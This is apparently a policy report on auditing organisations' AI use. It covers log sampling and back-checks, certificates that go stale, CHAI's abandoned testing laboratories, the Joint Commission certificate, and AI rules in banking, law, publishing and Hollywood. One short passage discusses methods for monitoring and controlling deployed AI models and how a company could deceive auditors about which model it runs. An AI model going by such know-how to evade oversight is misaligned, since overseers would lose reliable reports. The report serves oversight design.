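An auditor who visits a hospital, bank or insurer can examine five main kinds of evidence about how it uses AI.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How a careless member could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Whether a rule exists and who is responsible for it | Staff ignore the rule |
| Permissions | Which files, accounts and payments an AI agent can reach | The company widens access after the visit |
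| Logs | What the AI did, and when a person approved it | The person approved without reading |
| Incident records | What went wrong and how the company responded | Staff don't report incidents |
| Outcomes | How often the AI's decisions proved wrong, compared with other members | People who never complain don't appear in the figures |

Policies are the easiest to check, but an auditor learns the least from them. The auditor can learn more from permissions by logging in to a test copy of the system with the agent's credentials and trying to do what the code forbids.

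Logs are useful if the auditor picks which ones to read. Suppose a health insurer has promised clinical review, but no clinician opened the file in 3% of its refusals. An auditor who draws 100 refusals at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these cases. If the insurer picks the 100 refusals, the chance may be zero.

Random sampling doesn't help with a clinician who opens every file without reading it. For that, the auditor could have an independent doctor decide a sample of the same cases again, as in a back-check. Or the association could slip a few plainly wrong refusals into the clinicians' queue and see how many they catch. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever pays the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

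Most companies lease AI from a vendor, and Wright and colleagues note that neither an employer nor its auditor can usually examine the vendor's training data or how the tool works internally. This is a serious obstacle to testing for bias, but a smaller one to checking limits on permissions and approvals, which the adopter controls itself. Auditors also can't inspect a tool that nobody tells them about.

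Software can do some of the monitoring. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling deployed AI models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But their readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model. A company trying to deceive an auditor could, for instance, misstate which model it was running.

### Why a certificate goes out of date

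The boiler in a Gujarat textile plant changed little in the ten days between the auditor's visit and the back-checkers' visit, but an AI system can change in that time, and the company may not notice.

Suppose a bank passes an audit in January for an AI agent that drafts replies to customers. In February the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. In April a manager rewrites the agent's standing instructions to make it less cautious, because customers found it slow. In June the bank connects it to the payments system so that it can issue refunds. The bank still holds the January certificate, but that audit covered an agent that couldn't move money.

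The June change is probably the most dangerous, and it doesn't involve the model. Ansari argues that much of what an agent can do comes from the software that gives the model tools and memory, so a certificate for the model alone would miss this. If a company makes one important change a month on average, at irregular intervals, a certificate has only about a 5% chance of still describing its system three months later.

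A full audit after every change would cost too much. An association could instead require members to run a fixed set of tests whenever a model or its instructions change, keep the results for the auditor, and request a new inspection only when an agent gains access to something important. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works across an industry, and members might tune their systems to the tests.

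### Rules an association could adopt

The evidence suggests several rules for audits, though only the first two have strong experimental support, and that is from pollution.

1. Assign auditors by lottery and pay them a flat fee out of members' dues. This comes from the Gujarat experiment, where the researchers ran the lottery. An association should also give the job to an outsider, because otherwise its board would be choosing its own inspectors.
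2. Have a second auditor repeat one audit in five, without warning. This also comes from Gujarat. An auditor that passed ten members without checking would face an 89% chance that at least one of them got a second visit.
3. Pay auditors more for accuracy. The evidence from Gujarat is suggestive, and the rule makes sense only for limits that two auditors would score the same way.
4. Have auditors send their reports directly to the association, which publishes them. New York's experience shows the danger of leaving publication to the company. Direct reporting isn't enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors were already filing false readings directly with the regulator.
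5. Make every member list its AI tools each year and state which rules it thinks don't apply to it, and why. This would remove much of the ambiguity in New York, but it is untested, and auditors would need to compare the lists with purchasing and network records.
6. Let the auditor choose which logs and decisions to examine. The statistical case is strong, but nobody has tested the effect on companies that use AI.
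7. Require tests after each change, as described above. This is untested too.

Cost needn't be a serious obstacle. Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. AI audits would cost far more, but so would the safeguards they check. If an association has 60 members and an audit costs $50,000, auditing everyone would cost $3m a year and repeating 12 audits would add $600,000. The total, $60,000 per member, is much less than the $4m an insurer in the earlier example could save by dropping its reviews.

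Making members act on the results would be harder. Honest audits in Gujarat changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to punish them, but made little difference to the rest. An association that adopted all seven rules but could not penalise members would mainly learn more about which ones were breaking the code.

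## What happened when American hospitals tried to set shared rules for medical AI?

In late 2023 the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of American hospitals, technology companies and others, proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI. Hospitals could have read an independent assessment of a product before buying it, instead of relying on the seller's word. CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025. That October the country's top health officials accused CHAI of trying to become a regulator, and Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition. Hospitals now have written guidance and a voluntary certificate. By early December 2026, press reports had named only one holder of the certificate.

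### Who joined and who paid

CHAI is broader than a trade association because its members aren't all in the same business. They include hospitals and community clinics, which use AI; large technology companies and start-ups, which sell it; and medical societies and patient groups. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the most detailed history of the group, traces it to 2021. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor who is now its chief executive, helped found it while working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. CHAI relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024. It had 3,000 member organisations in June 2025, according to the Joint Commission (2025), the main American hospital accreditor.

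Founding health systems, including Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million to CHAI. Some start-ups agreed to share revenue with the group instead of paying a membership fee, on undisclosed terms. Revenue sharing gives CHAI a financial interest in those start-ups' sales, which is awkward because it also wants to arrange product testing.

The members also wanted different things from a test. A hospital would want it to be strict and a start-up would want it to be cheap, while a large technology company might not mind an expensive test that its smaller rivals couldn't afford.

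### The plan for 30 laboratories

CHAI's leaders set out the plan in *JAMA*, a medical journal. They borrowed the idea from other regulated industries, where independent assessors test products against defined safety standards. Anderson spoke of roughly 30 laboratories, spread across the country to cover different kinds of patients. He said at least 32 companies had expressed interest in using their technology to test AI tools.

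The Biden administration liked the idea, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lacked the staff to do the work itself. Two senior officials from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members. In June 2024 Republican members of Congress wrote to the FDA to object, mostly because Google and Microsoft were involved. They warned the agency against outsourcing its work to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Both officials left the board the next month. One had taken a new job overseeing AI at HHS, and the FDA said the other no longer needed to take part at that level.

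Federal support continued after the board seats ended, but was never very specific. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary announced that the administration would launch a national network of laboratories, and Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he didn't know what the announcement meant. In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, HHS published a strategy that cited the *JAMA* article and said the department "may consider" making rules to support private testing.

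CHAI hadn't worked out the details either. At its October 2024 meeting in Las Vegas, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and how poorer hospitals would see the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

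### Why CHAI dropped the laboratories

It was hard to decide who would pay for testing. Suppose a laboratory spends $300,000 testing an AI tool that predicts sepsis, and 300 hospitals are thinking of buying the tool. Split evenly, that is only $1,000 per hospital. But a hospital that hasn't paid can ask a colleague at one that has how the tool did, so each would prefer the others to pay. The vendor could pay instead, but then the laboratory would depend for income on the companies whose tools it tested, as auditors in Gujarat did before the reforms.

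CHAI could not have covered the cost from its founders' pledges. Even if each of the four health systems named above had given the full $1.25 million, the total would have been $5 million, or about $170,000 for each of 30 laboratories.

Intellectual property was another obstacle, especially if academic medical centres were to host the laboratories. Some of these centres develop AI themselves, so a vendor might have had to show its product to a potential competitor. Academic medical centres were also among CHAI's founders, which made the questions about conflicts of interest harder to answer.

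Anderson's explanation is that CHAI had misjudged what hospitals needed. He recalled a conversation in early 2025 with one of the country's best-funded hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models already in use. It had to check whether each model still worked, whether its performance was drifting, and whether it served some groups of patients worse than others. If "a handful" means five models and "millions" means $2 million, that's $400,000 per model each year, and a hospital with 100 tools would need $40 million a year at the same rate. The cost per tool would presumably fall with practice, and scheduling software needs less watching than software that reads scans. Still, a hospital in this position would understandably care more about monitoring than about a test before purchase.

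This account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why CHAI gave up the part of the job that competitors could most easily have shared. Many hospitals can split the cost of a shared test, but each has to do much of its own monitoring because a tool can work well in one place and badly in another. However, the hospital that pays for monitoring gets most of the benefit, so it has less temptation to leave the work to others.

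Critics inside the coalition blame its management. An executive who worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that it had rushed into specific projects before its members had agreed on a goal. CHAI didn't announce the change of direction until June 2025, about six months after the plan collapsed, and Anderson then described it as a difference in "naming conventions". That same month he told members that the laboratories were "not dead". Mara Lederman, a co-founder of Signal1, a CHAI partner company, was more forgiving. She compared CHAI to a technology start-up, which might well change how it describes itself every three months.

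It isn't clear whether any laboratory opened. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* says CHAI established two. Fierce Healthcare describes only a similar project, in which the company BeeKeeper AI tested heart-failure algorithms on data from two medical schools. BeeKeeper ran the algorithms inside a secure system on records stripped of patients' identities, which might have eased the worries about intellectual property. CHAI's other new partners mostly sold software that helps hospitals manage their own AI. In February 2026 CHAI asked its partners to stop describing themselves as certified by it.

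CHAI's federal allies left office at about the time the plan collapsed, so nobody can tell how much the loss of political backing, the cost problem, and poor management each contributed. The collapse also doesn't show that shared testing is unworkable, because hospitals never got the chance to decide whether to pay for the network's results. A smaller project, the American Heart Association's work with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for AI that predicts heart conditions and related diseases, may provide better evidence. If hospitals use the laboratory, that would suggest CHAI's main mistake was trying to cover all of medicine at once.

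### The "regulatory cartel" dispute

In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, attacked CHAI in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They argued that the Biden administration had given large technology companies and hospital systems the power to regulate their start-up competitors, and compared this to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. HHS would no longer let CHAI, or any other private group, act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised the article and wrote that CHAI must not build a "regulatory cartel".

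A cartel is normally a group of competitors who agree to fix prices or limit output, but O'Neill seems to have meant something looser. Becker's Hospital Review reports that he worried start-ups would feel pressure to join CHAI to compete. The section after next covers the separate question of whether a shared safety rule could break competition law.

The officials overstated CHAI's power. O'Neill himself stressed to Politico that it had no regulatory authority. The board seats they complained about had been non-voting, and the officials had given them up 15 months earlier. They also promised not to make taxpayers fund the testing laboratories, but CHAI had already abandoned those. CHAI had been so vague about this that the officials may not have known.

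Their concern about start-ups has more merit. Microsoft could easily afford a $300,000 test, but the same test could take a large part of a ten-person company's budget. If hospitals began to require a pass from a CHAI laboratory, the cost would keep some small companies out of the market even if every laboratory was honest. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in health start-ups and so had its own interests to protect, had made a similar argument against CHAI. But an unknown company with a good product might gain more from an independent test than a famous company would, because hospitals have less reason to trust it without one.

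The Boeing comparison is less persuasive, because utility executives also sit on the board of INPO, the nuclear inspection body. But a strong regulator backs INPO, and O'Neill wanted lighter regulation as well as less private oversight. At an event later in 2025, he said he had been on "the pro-innovation side, not the safety side", of the debate in California, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*. He also softened his position on CHAI a little, saying that private companies had a right to team up and say what they liked. He objected to any impression that CHAI was the regulator, or that companies had to pay it dues to be heard.

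Anderson replied in a letter to members that CHAI had "no regulatory mission or role" and that it developed best practices by consensus. He offered to meet with O'Neill's office and pointed out that CHAI's approach fitted the administration's AI plan. He later said the attack surprised him because the new administration had asked for several meetings with CHAI and they had seemed to go well.

Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, left after the criticism became public, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, stepped down from the board. Fierce Healthcare links the departures to the opinion piece but quotes neither company on its reasons. The timing suggests a connection, though either company might have been losing interest anyway. Anderson said that no hospitals or clinics had left and that several had joined, including Emory and the University of Virginia's health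 system. If so, CHAI kept the hospitals and clinics that use medical AI but lost two of the largest companies that sell technology.

For other industries, the dispute is mainly a warning about informal government support. The two board seats and the friendly speeches made CHAI look official without giving it any power over hospitals or vendors. They also tied it to one administration, so it became a target when the other party won. FINRA's authority over stockbrokers comes from a law, which a new president can't undo with a public statement. CHAI might still have been attacked if it had kept officials off its board, because its critics also disliked its ties to large technology companies.

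### What the Joint Commission certifies

Before the dispute, in June 2025, CHAI had formed a partnership with a less controversial ally, the Joint Commission, which evaluates more than 23,000 healthcare organisations and programmes. The two said their advice would reach over 80% of American healthcare organisations, though getting hospitals to change what they do is much harder than getting advice to them.

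In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which advises hospitals on seven subjects. CHAI followed with detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a certificate based on them in early June. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the five areas the certificate covers. The examples below come from the 2025 guidance and from Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

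| Area | Example of good practice |
|---|---|
| Governance | Written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI |
| Data management | Contracts that limit what a vendor may do with patients' data |
| Risk and bias reduction | A plan to find and reduce bias in the hospital's algorithms |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Regular checks of a tool's outputs against known values |
| Transparency, education and training | Telling patients when AI directly affects their care |

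The certificate is voluntary, and a hospital can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it. A hospital that doesn't apply keeps its ordinary accreditation, which matters much more because Medicare accepts it. The Joint Commission certifies the organisation and doesn't assess any of its AI tools. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) says the review also doesn't cover whether a hospital uses AI for appropriate purposes.

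This last omission matters most here. The certificate does require some costly safeguards, such as monitoring, but each hospital decides for itself which uses of AI to prohibit. Two certified hospitals could have opposite policies on letting AI recommend drug doses. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that CHAI expects each organisation to interpret even the playbooks' baseline controls in its own context. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, gives a decent reason for this flexibility, which is that the Joint Commission wanted a certificate that would suit small rural clinics as well as large hospital groups. But the flexibility leaves hospitals without a common limit that any of them could be caught breaking.

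The guidance on mistakes is similarly gentle, advising hospitals to report AI safety incidents voluntarily and confidentially to an independent organisation, which can pass on the lessons without naming the hospital. If an update makes a scan-reading tool miss more tumours, one hospital's report could warn hundreds of others. Confidentiality should make hospitals more willing to admit such failures. But patients can't use confidential reports to avoid a careless hospital, so they put little pressure on it to improve.

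### How a review works

The review seems better than a paperwork check. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first organisation to earn the certificate, and its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor uses the tracer method, which the Joint Commission also uses in ordinary hospital inspections.

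1. The assessor picks an AI tool from the hospital's inventory.
2. The hospital produces everything connected with the tool, including the vendor's contract, the data it used to evaluate the tool, and its assessment of the risks.
3. The assessor interviews the people who are supposed to use the tool, and asks whether they follow it, ignore it or have never heard of it.

For Hackensack Meridian, the assessor chose a long, complicated contract with one of its biggest corporate partners. An emergency nurse told the assessor that staff treat the AI's output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

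Letting the assessor choose the tool is a strength, but the assessor can choose only from the hospital's own list, so tools that staff use without permission go unchecked. The chance of finding a problem also depends on how many tools the assessor traces. If ten of a hospital's 100 tools were badly managed, an assessor who traced one tool would have a 10% chance of picking a badly managed one, and an assessor who traced five would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one. The assessor also asks how the hospital evaluated a tool but doesn't repeat the evaluation, so a well-documented tool could still give wrong answers.

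Applicants pay the Joint Commission a fee based on their type and size, which creates the usual conflict of interest in auditing. But the Joint Commission also has to protect its reputation, which is worth far more than one applicant's fee.

### Who holds the certificate

Hackensack Meridian, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, announced its certificate at the end of July 2026. The announcement's opening summary is labelled "AI generated", which is consistent with the section on transparency (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). The 18 hospitals are about 0.4% of the 4,400 in the accreditation study described earlier.

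By early December, press coverage had identified only one certificate holder. The Joint Commission may have certified others without publicity, and in August Anderson said that many of CHAI's health systems were preparing to apply. No one had reported a refusal either, but a rejected applicant has little reason to announce it. Without knowing how many organisations have applied, it's impossible to say whether the certificate is hard to get.

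The first certification probably changed little at the hospitals that received it. Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026) reports that the process took three weeks, while the organisation's own rules for AI had been in use for four years. A well-prepared applicant came first, which is the reverse of adverse selection and makes sense for a new certificate that brings prestige but little legal protection. Applicants that have to fix something before they can pass will better show whether the Joint Commission can change behaviour. There should be many of them, since Healthcare Dive cites surveys in which more than 80% of physicians used AI at work, but only 27% of clinicians knew how their organisation was governing it.

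Hospitals and their suppliers can also seek accreditation elsewhere. URAC, another accreditor, gave its first three healthcare AI accreditations in August (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American College of Radiology will start its own programme with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). A specialist body may well ask radiologists harder questions than a general accreditor would. But if several certificates come to cover the same things, a hospital will be able to choose the easiest one, just as a company can choose a lenient auditor.

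None of this shows whether a particular tool works. On 2 December 2026 Anderson argued that the main obstacle for AI in healthcare was a lack of proof that the tools work, more than any policy problem. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that states are now setting up "sandboxes", supervised programmes for testing healthcare AI. States have a public mandate that CHAI lacked, but someone will still have to pay for the tests.

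## What limits on AI have other sectors agreed to?

American hospitals have a voluntary certificate that lets each hospital decide which uses of AI to prohibit. Publishing, banking, law and film also have rules on AI, but these vary widely in how enforceable they are.

| | Who wrote it | What it demands | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative industries' charter | Writers' organisations | Permission before putting someone's work into generative AI; a published AI policy | Nobody | None |
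| Financial services framework | Financial companies, their trade associations and the US Treasury | Up to 230 control objectives | The company itself, and perhaps government examiners | None directly |
| Lawyers' duties | The American Bar Association interprets them; courts set and enforce them | Checking AI output before filing it | Judges and opposing lawyers | Sometimes a payment, typically of a few thousand dollars, or a suspension |
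| Hollywood contracts | The studios' association and the unions | Consent for digital copies of actors; limits on AI-generated ones | The unions, then an arbitrator | Damages |

The Hollywood contracts forbid some profitable uses of AI and provide a way to enforce the ban. The charter contains a similar ban but no way to enforce it. Lawyers may use AI as much as they like, but they must do checks that reduce the time it saves. The financial framework mostly requires paperwork, although a few of its controls require more than that.

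The order of the last two is debatable, since a court can end a lawyer's career and an arbitrator has no comparable power over a studio. Hollywood comes last because its limits bind companies and cover more of the ways they might want to use AI.

### The creative industries' charter

The Society of Authors, which represents British writers, launched the Ethical AI Charter on 14 October 2026. According to Davis (2026), in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*, the society wrote it with writers' groups in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and with a British alliance of creators' organisations. The charter is for publishers, agents, producers, prize bodies and trade associations to sign.

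Signatories to the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) promise to train their staff, assess the risks of each use of generative AI, publish a policy and disclose when AI-generated content is a material part of a work. They also promise not to put existing or commissioned work into a generative AI system without the rightsholder's permission.

The promise to get writers' permission is a real restraint. Suppose a literary agency receives 5,000 manuscripts a year and could have a model summarise them all for a few hundred dollars. If it signs, it has to ask each writer first and pay a human reader whenever a writer refuses, while a rival that hasn't signed can summarise every manuscript without asking.

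But a signatory could run them too, and probably nobody outside its office would know. A company's representative signs by filling in an online form. The charter doesn't provide for inspections, a complaints procedure or expulsion. The published policies might help a little, because a writer who learned that an agency had broken its own policy could embarrass it.

The charter's web page lists seven signatories. Four are writers' organisations, which have little reason to feed manuscripts into AI, and only one, Alma Books, is a book publisher. The Authors Guild, which helped to create the charter, isn't on the list. The charter is only weeks old, so more publishers may join. The chair of the Society of Authors' board, who writes bestselling novels as Sam Blake, told Davis that she would encourage all her publishers to sign. An author with her sales could also ask for the permission rule in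 her own book contract, where a court could enforce it whether or not the publisher had signed the charter.

### The banks' 230 control objectives

On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, co-authored by the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the public-private group behind the framework included an industry council of more than 70 organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard, and a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies. Persistent Systems' *The AI Governance Debt* reports that 108 financial institutions shaped the framework.

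A control objective describes something a company should have in place to manage a risk. The number that apply depends on how much the company uses AI. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains that each company fills in a questionnaire, which places it in one of four stages. Only 21 objectives apply at the first stage, where AI plays no part in critical business decisions, while all 230 apply at the last, where AI makes autonomous decisions using sensitive data or the company's own models.

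The company answers the questionnaire itself, so it can reduce its workload by placing itself a stage too low. It could also choose too low a stage by accident, because employees may find ways to use unapproved AI tools, as the Cyber Risk Institute warns in its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

For example, the first objective, GV-1.1.1, covers identifying the laws, regulations and contracts that apply to a company's AI, building them into its policies and operations, and verifying compliance as the requirements change. Here is how 2026 might have gone for a bank that uses AI to score loan applications.

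1. In February the bank lists the rules that apply to its loan model, including SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing the risks of models.
2. In April the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator replace SR 11-7 with new guidance, as Wolters Kluwer's *Introducing the Trusted AI Value Index* (2026) reports. Somebody at the bank has to notice.
3. The bank compares the two documents, rewrites its policy and changes how its staff test the model.
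4. A few months later, somebody checks that the staff are following the new policy, and keeps the evidence.

This work is useful because references can quickly go out of date. KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the framework's main references, and it was out of date within about two months. But the objective adds no prohibitions beyond those already in law or contracts. A bank could document its compliance with GV-1.1.1 without considering whether it should use AI to score loans.

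Some other objectives come closer to a safety restraint. American Banker mentions human oversight roles that prevent unchecked autonomous decisions, and a mechanism for shutting down a system that behaves inconsistently. These cost money, and a bank might well save by not having a shutdown procedure. American Banker describes the framework as "explicitly mandating" the shutdown mechanism, which is misleading because implementing the framework is not mandatory (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

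The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents the framework as a way to support "quicker and more widespread adoption" of AI, so its purpose isn't to limit banks' use of AI either. Good controls might make a cautious bank willing to use more AI, which may be sensible but isn't restraint.

### How a voluntary framework could come to bind

The law firm ZwillGen predicts in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) that the framework will matter in examinations and contract negotiations even if no regulator formally adopts it.

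Suppose a bank's AI agent sends payments to the wrong accounts for six hours because nobody knows how to switch it off. The bank already has a legal duty to operate safely, so a government examiner can ask why it had no shutdown procedure when its industry's framework included one, without treating the framework as law. The bank would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. FINRA could use its flexible rule on supervising brokers in much the same way.

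The framework also helps examiners know what to ask for. KPMG reports that the framework's reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of good evidence for every objective, or 920 examples of evidence in all. A bank that has none of the four for an important objective will have to explain why. But ZwillGen points out that the examples don't guarantee that a regulator will be satisfied, so a bank can't rely on them alone.

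Contracts could also help enforce limits on AI. A bank can refuse to buy an AI system unless the vendor agrees to announce model updates, allow audits and let the bank cancel if the vendor breaks either promise. These terms protect the bank from its vendor but do little to protect other banks from that bank. That would require someone the bank depends on, such as its insurer, to demand that it adopt the controls.

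ZwillGen was writing two weeks after the release, so all this was a forecast. Even full compliance would do little about one risk that institutions share. The Cyber Risk Institute told the Financial Stability Board that good practice at individual institutions may not fully address systemic risks, such as dependence on the same few suppliers. For example, fifty banks could meet all 230 objectives and still all be exposed to the same fraud if they use the same detection model and a criminal finds a way around it.

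### Lawyers and invented cases

In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The following year the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how lawyers' existing professional duties apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, lawyers who manage a firm "must establish clear policies" on the permissible use of AI, and how much checking a lawyer needs to do depends on the tool and the task.

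The ABA is a voluntary association that can't take away anyone's licence, and its ethics opinions are advice. The state courts that license lawyers and the judges who read their filings can enforce rules. Some courts have added their own. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a southern state's new requirement to verify in filings that the legal authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify their use of AI and decided against it. That decision may not matter much, because lawyers are already responsible for what is in the filings they sign.

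Users of specialised AI tools still need to check the answers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that look up documents before answering. The tools have probably improved since.

The penalties vary widely. Vaquill reviewed a public database of court decisions about invented material and found 587 American entries that involved a lawyer. Only 158 of them recorded a payment, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

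A $3,000 fine alone is too small to deter anyone. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes $600 of a junior lawyer's time. If the AI invents a case in one brief out of ten, and somebody notices half the time, skipping the check carries at most a 5% chance of a fine, or an expected cost of at most $150. A firm that cared only about fines would skip the check. Checking is worthwhile because skipping it also risks losing the client, the case or the right to practise.

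The duty has a great advantage over most association codes because opposing lawyers read the briefs and have an incentive to find fake citations. A lawyer can't choose a lenient opponent the way a textile plant in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opponents have learned to ask for their costs, and that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge who had already imposed sanctions that ended a case ordered the lawyer in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. This check only works for documents that an opponent sees, so a client may never find out that a private letter of advice cites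 an invented case.

A firm can also do all the paperwork and still break the duty. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd. The defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' side admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and the next day filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer responsible chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and Brinsa adds that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The policy and training records would presumably have satisfied an assessor who asked to see them. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

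### Does the rising count mean that the duty has failed?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, runs the database that Vaquill analysed. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025) and had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) said that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

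Most of these cases don't involve lawyers, so they are weaker evidence against the duty than they appear. Vaquill counted 885 American entries, out of 1,492, in which people were representing themselves. These people have no law licence to lose, and many have probably never heard of Opinion 512.

The count also doesn't measure how many filings lawyers now write with AI. American entries involving lawyers rose nearly fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. If the number of AI-assisted filings had grown from 10,000 to 200,000, the failure rate would have fallen from 14 per 10,000 to about 10. Nobody knows the real figures. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. New users alone can't explain the rise in entries, but existing users may be using AI for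 far more of their work.

Judges and opponents have also become better at spotting fakes. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains much, because better detection should have turned up plenty of older cases too. That may not follow, since nobody rereads the briefs in a lawsuit that ended in 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists only fakes that a court has addressed, so one that everyone missed in 2023 will probably never appear. More enforcement therefore raises the count, even if lawyers are behaving no worse.

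The latest figures, however, show a fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this fall may disappear, because decisions can take a while to reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, at least 33 of those additions are from earlier quarters.

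Even a real fall in fake citations wouldn't show that the duty to check them works. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models, which would reduce the number of fakes even if no lawyer checked anything. Subtler mistakes may also be replacing the obvious ones. Hicks warns that AI can cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, which only a careful reader will catch.

A better test would draw a random sample of lawyers' filings each year and check every citation in them. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers a tool that can do the first part of the checking by matching citations against more than 18 million in its collection. Comparing states before and after they adopt a verification rule would then give some idea of whether the rule changes what lawyers do.

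### What the Hollywood contracts forbid

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers negotiates for the major studios and streaming services. Its agreements with the writers' and actors' unions apply to all the companies it represents, so competing employers accept the same limits on AI at the same time.

Both main contracts were up for renewal in 2026. Writers approved theirs in April with 90.38% of the vote, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026), and it runs until May 2030. Members of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, finished voting on 4 June. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42% voted in favour, but Dalton's *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) puts turnout at only about 19%. That contract runs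 until the end of June 2030. In October, the union's members also ratified new television animation contracts with the Alliance, according to Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026).

The actors' contract has the more detailed AI terms. Many concern digital replicas, which are digital copies of real performers. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the main changes.

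- **Replicas made without a scan.** A studio can now build a replica from ordinary footage, so the contract extends the existing protections to replicas made this way.
- **Dubbing.** A studio will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. This applies only to productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. The previous contract let studios do it without asking.
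- **Strikes.** A studio can't use a replica during a strike where the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.
- **Pay.** If a producer uses a replica that it didn't create, such as one the actor already owns, it has to pay at least the daily minimum rate.
- **AI training.** A studio that sells an outside company the right to train a public AI system on actors' performances has to notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal.

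The dubbing rule clearly forbids a profitable use of AI, since a studio could otherwise release a film in twenty languages in the star's voice without asking. The training rule is much weaker, because it gives the union a letter and a meeting but no veto.

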